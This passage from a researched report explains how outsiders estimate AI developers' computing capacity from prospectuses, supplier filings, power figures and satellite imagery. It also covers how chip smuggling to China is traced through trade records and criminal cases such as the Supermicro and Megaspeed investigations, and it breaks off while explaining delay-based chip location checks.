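| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | On breach or missed milestones; $34.9 billion also depends on a building lease |
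| AMD | AMD GPUs | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

The amounts differ in kind. Google's is a minimum, and Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less. SpaceX's is a maximum, and AMD's is an expectation without a fixed sum. Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on more TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

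This is why published totals for Anthropic's commitments run from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. The lowest comes from a Reuters report on the confidential draft, which CNA published in September as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). That total equals the sum of the draft's figures for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD. Reuters also reported that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of it or had to pay regardless of use, which matches the combined share of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) used the October filing and included the future TPU purchases in its total.

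The filing's table of contractual obligations was blank in six confidential versions and the first public one, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Anthropic filled it in on November 2 with a total of $895.4 billion, which excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion for deals without fixed sums. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, with the last payments due in 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Figures for individual contracts also changed. Microsoft's minimum was $31.4 billion in the draft that Reuters saw and $44.9 billion in October, so a cited figure should include the version it comes from.

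The risk factors, which list what could go wrong, identify dependencies further up the supply chain than the contracts do, but such lists seldom give quantities. Anthropic warned of its dependence on TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, although TSMC isn't among the suppliers in the table. Anthropic also described its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*).

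A prospectus is stronger evidence than a press release because investors can sue over false statements in it. But the SEC doesn't check the facts, and the cover of Anthropic's filing warns that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

### What suppliers disclose about their customers

The same contracts should appear in the suppliers' accounts, but the largest contracts are often the hardest to find there. capefearadvisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Google includes its Anthropic deal in a cloud backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars, while SpaceX, for which one customer matters far more, named Anthropic and gave the price.

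Public companies also report customer concentration, meaning how much of their revenue depends on a few buyers. Many use 10% of revenue as the threshold for mentioning a customer, usually without naming it. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia also described an indirect buyer, "one AI research and deployment company" that had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia didn't give a percentage, and its wording leaves open whether the company accounted for more than 10%.

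A cloud company's filings can help estimate a developer's compute even when they don't name customers. CoreWeave reported about $2 billion of revenue for the first quarter of 2026. One customer accounted for 45% of it, another for 20%, and no other customer for more than 10%. Epoch AI identifies the top two as Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta must have paid CoreWeave less than $200 million that quarter, or less than $800 million a year at that rate. Meta's contract with CoreWeave is worth $14.2 billion through 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year. At most about a third of the contracted capacity was therefore generating revenue several months after the two companies announced the deal.

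### Why a commitment is not installed hardware

As in Meta's contract, the gap usually arises because the customer signs before the supplier builds. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense when a supplier makes the capacity available. In the third quarter of 2026, its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, or about 1% of the total it had committed to. That quarterly expense is a much better guide to the hardware Anthropic was using than the total commitment is.

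Some of the promised capacity may never exist. Either side can end most of the Lambda contract if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the building in time. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late.

Long-term commitments can also understate how much compute a developer uses, because they may not include short-term purchases. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices when demand exceeded its capacity in the third quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

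Contracts also differ in what they cover. Cloud contracts cover the chips, the building, the electricity and the provider's profit. Anthropic's leases from Broadcom cover equipment, and under a plan called Anthropic Direct other companies will supply the land, power and daily operation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Dividing the value of both kinds of contract by the same price per chip would give misleading chip counts.

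The leases also complicate ownership, because one company can own the chips while another uses them and a third bears much of the financial risk. In a $63 billion deal announced on October 26, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover part of the lenders' loss, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

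### Turning spending and power into chips

To get from money to hardware, Epoch AI divides what a developer spends by the price of renting an H100-equivalent for a year:

H100e = yearly spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Press reports put Anthropic's cloud bill at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Anthropic's fleet grew over both years, so by December 2024 it was spending at a higher annual rate than the 2024 total. Epoch AI estimates that rate at $3.58 billion. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that would pay for about 209,000 H100e.

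Epoch AI prefers a different method for OpenAI, because OpenAI disclosed the electrical power its compute used: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this is probably IT power, the peak draw of the servers and networking equipment without cooling and other building services. It assumes OpenAI received the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, and divides the power by what each type of chip needs. The delay affects the estimate because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

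The corresponding figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI acknowledges that a rival may be biased and allows for a larger error. It estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about half of this power. They provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the Nvidia and Google chips, and the mix works out at about 865:

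1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Every number in this calculation is uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI gives each input a range of plausible values, weighted by how likely they are. A computer draws one value for each input, does the calculation, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of a 90% interval. For Anthropic, the power ranges from about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts and the Trainium2 share from 35% to 70%. The power affects the result much more, since raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

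Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, belong to companies that own chips, so Epoch AI starts from the parent company's fleet. These are its estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100e:

| Owner | Maker of the chips | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google | 3.73 | 3.07–4.55 |
| Google | Nvidia | 1.23 | 0.95–1.58 |
| Meta | Nvidia | 1.84 | 1.42–2.37 |
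| Meta | AMD | 0.46 | 0.34–0.61 |

Google's chips total about 5 million H100e, but chips take time to install, and Epoch AI estimates that only 69% were running. To estimate DeepMind's share of the running chips, Epoch AI uses a statement by Alphabet's finance chief that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. It assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, since Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, and 57% of the other half. DeepMind's share is therefore 46% of the running chips, or about 1.58 million H100e.

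The results for four developers at the end of 2025, again in millions of H100e, are:

| Developer | Main evidence | Where the compute came from | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | Mainly Nvidia chips, rented from cloud providers | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's fleet and an assumed share | Google's TPUs and Nvidia chips | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
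| Anthropic | A power figure from OpenAI's memo | Mainly Amazon and Google | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's fleet and an assumed share | Meta's Nvidia and AMD chips, perhaps some rented | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the four is uncertain. They depend on judgment as well as data. For Meta, the crucial input is how compute was split between the lab and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI uses a range of 33% to 80% and calls this "pretty rough".

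The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic depends partly on how Epoch AI attributes the compute used to run their models inside cloud providers' own products. Epoch AI counts this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it and books all the revenue, but not for OpenAI, which before 2026 did not pay for it and booked only 20% of the revenue. Including Microsoft's use of OpenAI models could raise OpenAI's figure by up to a quarter, to about 2.2 million.

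For OpenAI at the end of 2025, estimates from spending and power are close, at 1.64 million H100e from its reported spending and 1.74 million from its power. A year earlier they were further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. For Anthropic, the two methods conflict. The memo put its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% as large. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain the difference, and so could an error in either figure.

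Estimates for individual data centers provide a check on Anthropic's figure. Epoch AI estimates that an Indiana campus in Project Rainier, Amazon's program for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e. A site in Mississippi may have added 200,000 H100e. With the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic also rents, a total above one million H100e is plausible. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI used the same Indiana campus to estimate the Trainium2 share.

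These figures are almost a year old and predate most of the capacity in Anthropic's prospectus. The SpaceX deal began in May 2026 and Microsoft's minimum only in November.

### Measuring a data center from outside

Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news, permits and satellite images. After reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found buildings there and recognized them as Amazon's because they matched the company's buildings in Indiana.

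A large data center can look like a warehouse from above, but it has cooling units with big fans, rows of backup generators and usually an electrical substation nearby. Cooling is the most informative of these. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site needs enough cooling for its chips at full power. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

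IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power capacity of the whole site divided by that of its IT equipment. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

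A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a good test of Epoch AI's model for estimating cooling capacity. Satellite images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model calculates 210.5 megawatts of cooling from these. A permit gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 3 gallons a minute to one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, so the permitted flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

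Both figures describe cooling capacity, which lies somewhere between IT power and total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be between about 175 and 210 megawatts. The match also can't show how much of the cooling Google was using at the time.

A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, but at the largest AI data centers backup capacity increasingly falls short of peak demand. For Stargate Abilene, the site that serves OpenAI, Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

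### From power to a number of chips

Once it has the IT power, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers processors, memory and networking inside the AI servers, and the IT overhead covers the other computing equipment in the building. Epoch AI uses a combined figure of 1.74 for chips from makers other than Nvidia.

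Suppose Birch Cloud, the invented company that rents its own chips to Tarn, has a data center with 100 megawatts of IT power. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt and needs 1.74 kilowatts of IT power in total, the site can power about 57,000 chips. Each chip is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so they would provide about 132,000 H100e. But Birch has installed only 50,000 chips, or 115,000 H100e, so the estimate is 15% too high even though every input is correct.

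The estimate would be further off if the 100 megawatts came from a permit covering the whole site. At a peak PUE of 1.4, only 71 megawatts would be left for IT equipment, enough for about 41,000 chips.

Usually an outsider doesn't know the type of chip either. Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying a quarter before the site opened. Using the power figures in its models of OpenAI and Anthropic, the same 100 megawatts could hold:

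| Chip | Number of chips | Capacity in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 115,000 | 75,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 48,000 | 121,000 |

Mistaking a building's H100s for GB200s would overstate its compute by about three quarters, even if the power estimate were correct.

### Errors and missing sites

Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. It knew the actual cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was nearly exact in both. Where it had another reference, such as a chip count, predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. However, Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so errors may be larger at new sites.

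Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts. Estimates of the number of chips are less certain because they also depend on a guess about the type of chip.

The biggest mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and their cooling model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centers can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them. This is a serious gap for anyone tracing Anthropic's supply.

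On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The share is an estimate because the world total comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. Data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute, and some governments don't publish permits.

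Epoch AI's datasets also depend on one another. It uses chip purchases to help decide which chips to assign to a building, and power figures from its data center research to help decide how many chips to assign to OpenAI. Two of its estimates may therefore agree because they share a mistake. The Omaha case is more convincing because the permit came from outside Epoch AI.

### From a building to a training run

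A data center's size doesn't show which developer uses it, and Epoch AI notes that developers' arrangements with cloud providers for particular sites are often secret. The evidence for the Indiana campus is good. Many reports say that Amazon built it for Anthropic, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its only or main user. For the Mississippi site, Epoch AI relies on at least one industry analyst and considers exclusive use by Anthropic likely but less certain.

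Tracing a supplier's chips to a particular model is harder than tracing them to a customer. Amazon is a reasonable guess for the supplier of the chips behind much of Claude Opus 5's training. Alba and colleagues reported that in April 2026 Anthropic called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". But Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is larger and runs for fewer years, and Anthropic (2026) confirmed that it trains Claude on Google's and Nvidia's chips as well as Amazon's. None of this evidence concerns Opus 5 in particular.

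Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least $5.9 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, but Anthropic doesn't break this amount down by supplier. It manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and its own software moves work among the different kinds of chip, so a building may be used to train a model one month and to answer customers' questions the next.

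The size of a fleet sets an upper limit on a training run. If Anthropic had used all of its estimated 1.19 million H100e on one model for 90 days, at a third of peak speed, the run would have totaled about 6 × 10^27 operations, ten times as many as Tarn's run at Birch. The actual runs must have been smaller, because Anthropic was also serving customers and doing other research, but the estimate can't show by how much.

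Companies sometimes disclose which chips or site they use to train a model. Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. In the same passage, it disclosed that Anthropic was also renting capacity there, so the site's full size would overstate the compute SpaceX had available for Grok 5.

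## Following chips through customs records and criminal cases

Prospectuses, permits and satellite images work best on companies with little reason to hide their hardware. They help much less with diversion, which means sending chips sold to a permitted buyer or country on to one that is not allowed to receive them. Diverted chips are the hardest inputs to trace because smugglers falsify the records investigators normally use. The chipmaker's books show a sale to a lawful customer, and investigators often cannot follow the chips any further.

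### Which chips the United States restricts

The first US rules, from October 2022, required a license to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on arithmetic speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Chinese companies could buy these legally until the US tightened the rules in October 2023. Nvidia then made a much slower chip, the H20, which it could sell in China until April 2025. The US allowed H20 sales again in July 2025 and approved licenses for the faster H200 that December, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

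An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data center is therefore not proof of smuggling. An investigator also needs to know which chip it is and when it arrived.

Until recently, Chinese companies could also generally rent restricted chips in data centers outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to send advanced chips to foreign data centers that supply Chinese companies with significant amounts of compute. It also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts companies headquartered in the US.

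### Comparing two countries' trade records

A shipment between two countries should appear in both countries' customs records. Economists call the paired figures mirror trade statistics, and a large mismatch can be a sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its research, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

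The direction of the gap fits that explanation. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so an importer there can declare them openly, while an exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide the destination.

Lawful trade can also cause a gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sending them. If a distributor in Singapore bought servers assembled in Malaysia and sold them on to China, Malaysia could record an export to Singapore, and China could record an import from Malaysia. Hong Kong causes a similar problem because UN trade data treats it as separate from China, as AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out, while US export rules treat it as part of China.

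The two countries may also classify the same goods differently, for example as servers in one and computer parts in the other. China includes freight and insurance in the value of imports and Malaysia leaves them out of exports, but those costs are far too small to make one figure six times the other. Goods still in transit at the end of the period make little difference to a two-year total. Rerouting through a third country is the alternative explanation that most needs checking, starting with Malaysia's recorded exports to Singapore and Hong Kong.

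Even if smuggling caused the entire gap in server records, the gap wouldn't show how many AI chips were smuggled, because many servers contain none. Searching for chips instead would miss most of those mounted in servers, since they usually cross the border as part of the server. AEI calculates that the US must import a net 15% or so of the world's chips to match its use of them, but the US reports only 3% of world chip imports.

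Epoch AI also has a database of AI chip imports that combines customs records with data on domestic production. Epoch estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. These figures are useful for comparing countries but don't identify the companies that received the chips.

### Shipments and purchases with names attached

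Records of individual shipments can list the sender, the buyer and the product. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used such records from Southeast Asia along with Chinese government documents and corporate registries. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 on average, which is roughly the price of one server with eight chips.

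The Chinese documents show that universities and research institutes in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips from companies without credentials, as part of much larger contracts. Most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defense industry.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Its search of government documents covered about six months and counted chips only if a document named them, so it would miss any that a smuggler declared as "computer parts". A smaller study of trade data by AEOW/INPACT (2025) found six shipments to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total.

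The 50 shipments are worth less than half a percent of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese figures. Investigators have learned about much larger quantities from criminal cases and the press.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 on behalf of buyers in China.

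iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* sets out the alleged route. Supermicro assembled the servers in the US, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of the orders, and prosecutors allege that most of these servers reached China. The only amount they tie to specific dates is about $510 million, for servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025.

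The indictment also alleges that the group used non-working replicas to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff, who came to check that the buyer still had the servers. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, reports that surveillance cameras recorded people using hair dryers to move labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector would therefore have had to switch the machines on, rather than just count boxes and read labels, to detect the replicas.

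Financial filings would probably not have exposed the buyer either. It accounted for 5% of what Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Many companies report a large customer when its share reaches 10%.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice. His plea doesn't prove the charges against Liaw and Chang or establish how many servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*, and Chang was still at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

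Supermicro is not a defendant. It says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating with investigators. It dismissed Sun and cut ties with Liaw and Chang.

### The Megaspeed case

The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is mainly a mismatch in chip counts. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the other 50,000 or so could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't count.

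In November, the Department of Justice (2026) published a short history of the US investigation. The Commerce Department began it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It announced no charges in the statement, and its investigations can end without any.

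On November 25, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so they need a license for American goods and will probably not get one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. It did not find that they had diverted anything.

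Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Malaysia is investigating whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there re-exported hardware, though Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that any had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Another listed company is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called the subsidiary's inclusion a mistake and said it had never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

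Alibaba is also Megaspeed's largest customer, according to the Financial Times, as cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. A Chinese developer could therefore have used Megaspeed's chips even if all of them stayed in Southeast Asia. Renting chips outside China to a Chinese company was generally legal at the time, so this connection doesn't by itself suggest smuggling.

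Supermicro says Megaspeed has never been a customer, so the two cases appear to involve different servers.

### Estimating the total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses these cases to estimate how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It makes one estimate from chips leaving lawful channels and another from the market for them inside China. In principle the two should match, because a smuggled chip has to leave lawful channels and then enter that market.

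The first calculation starts with a list of alleged cases covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, so almost 90% of the listed total depends on two cases in which no court has established the quantity. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty by assuming that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers went to China, along with between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also reduces the total, typically by a fifth, because some reports may be wrong.

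Epoch AI then adjusts for undiscovered smuggling, and the detection rate it assumes has the largest effect on the estimate. If investigators had found 100,000 H100e, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25% and a million at 10%. Epoch AI's median detection rate is about 25%. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, though a note gives 10% to 60%. It based the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion, about 25%, and corporate fraud, 33%. It expects smuggling to be easier to detect than to stop, since catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. After these adjustments, its median estimate of the total is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

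The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, based on reporting by journalists who contacted sellers. It assumes that most sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and allows for larger sellers during the H20 ban. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

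Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates into a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It gives the diversion cases more weight because prosecutors specified quantities, yet the combined median is closer to the resale figure. This is because both simulations produce a few very high totals, and averaging them with ordinary ones raises the median.

The Malaysian trade gap provides a rough check. If all $3.2 billion went to servers with the same mix and price of chips as Supermicro's, they would contain about 180,000 H100e. That is well below Epoch AI's lower bound, but the gap covers only one route, and some of the servers may also appear in the criminal cases.

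Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk estimated the total through 2025. The table gives median estimates in H100 equivalents (H100e), using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure.

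| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

ChinaTalk took its figure for 2024 from CNAS, but its estimate in the table is higher because it counted all 140,000 chips as equal to H100s, while CNAS assumed some were older, slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI counted more chips, about 280,000 against 216,000. Epoch AI also assumed that a larger share were Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell models.

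The overlap between the intervals is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI based its resale calculation on the CNAS model and all three estimates rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. A single case can also change the results. After the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000. If a court found that far fewer servers had reached China, both ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates would need to fall.

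CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

Smuggled chips may also matter less to Chinese developers than chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. About a million of these are in foreign data centers, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled compute. Epoch AI's finding that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute leaves out chips rented abroad.

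### Nvidia's position

Nvidia long denied that chips were being diverted. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. In December 2025 the company said its own review of Megaspeed had found no diversion, although Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed six months earlier.

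Nvidia also argues that smuggled chips are of little use. Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that data centers built with them would fail without Nvidia's support and repairs, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). The argument is more plausible for a large cluster, where faults are frequent, than for a university with a few servers. ChinaTalk agrees that Nvidia wouldn't service smuggled clusters but says it is unclear how easily other engineers could repair them. Brokers' prices also count against Nvidia's argument. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay for hardware they couldn't use.

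Nvidia has since softened its position. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he wanted to "get to the bottom" of the reports about Megaspeed. Nvidia has released software to help detect smuggled chips, and a proposed Chip Security Act would require location tracking. US prosecutors are treating the company as a witness, not a suspect.

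### From smuggled chips to a particular model

DeepSeek's chips have attracted the most attention of any Chinese developer's. In April 2025, the US House committee on competition with China said in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were under US export restrictions at the time of the report. This wording leaves out when DeepSeek got the chips, and Chinese companies could lawfully buy Nvidia's H800s until October 2023 and its H20s until April 2025.

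DeepSeek's technical report for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, says that the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers had legally bought more than 116,000 H800s, over 50 times as many as the run needed. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, V3 did not require smuggled chips.

Both accounts can be true, because the committee described the chips DeepSeek had access to, while the technical report describes a single training run. DeepSeek's total excludes its earlier research and experiments, which could have used other hardware. Outsiders can't use customs records to confirm that the run used 2,048 chips, because the records don't show how chips were used after they arrived.

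In December 2025, an unverified report claimed that DeepSeek was training its next models on smuggled Blackwell chips (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*). According to the report, smugglers had installed the chips in foreign data centers, dismantled them and taken them to China. Nvidia called the claim far-fetched, but its statement, quoted by Gizmodo, shows only that the company had seen no substantiation and received no tips about such "phantom data centers".

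Evidence about Chinese models in general is also indirect. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware is known, only two had used Chinese chips. The other 20 relied on foreign chips, but their developers could have bought those chips before the US restricted them. To connect a diverted chip to one of these models, an investigator would need to match the chip's serial number to a data center and then obtain the developer's records of what ran there.

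## Checking where chips are and who uses them

Customs records and criminal cases usually expose a diverted chip months or years after its diversion. Investigators can learn more quickly by checking chips while they run. A chip in a data center is normally connected to a network and can prove its identity by signing a message. The time it takes to reply sets a limit on how far away it can be. To find out who uses the chip, investigators need other evidence, mainly cloud providers' customer records.

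### How a delay-based location check works

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly must be close to the sender. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favors timing replies over using GPS, internet addresses or cell towers, all of which an attacker can fool with cheap equipment. GPS signals also don't easily reach chips inside data centers.

The check has five steps:

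1. A server at a known place, or "landmark", sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.
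5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all their circles overlap.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, or 200 kilometers a millisecond. IAPS therefore calculates:

Maximum distance in km = one-way time in milliseconds × 200

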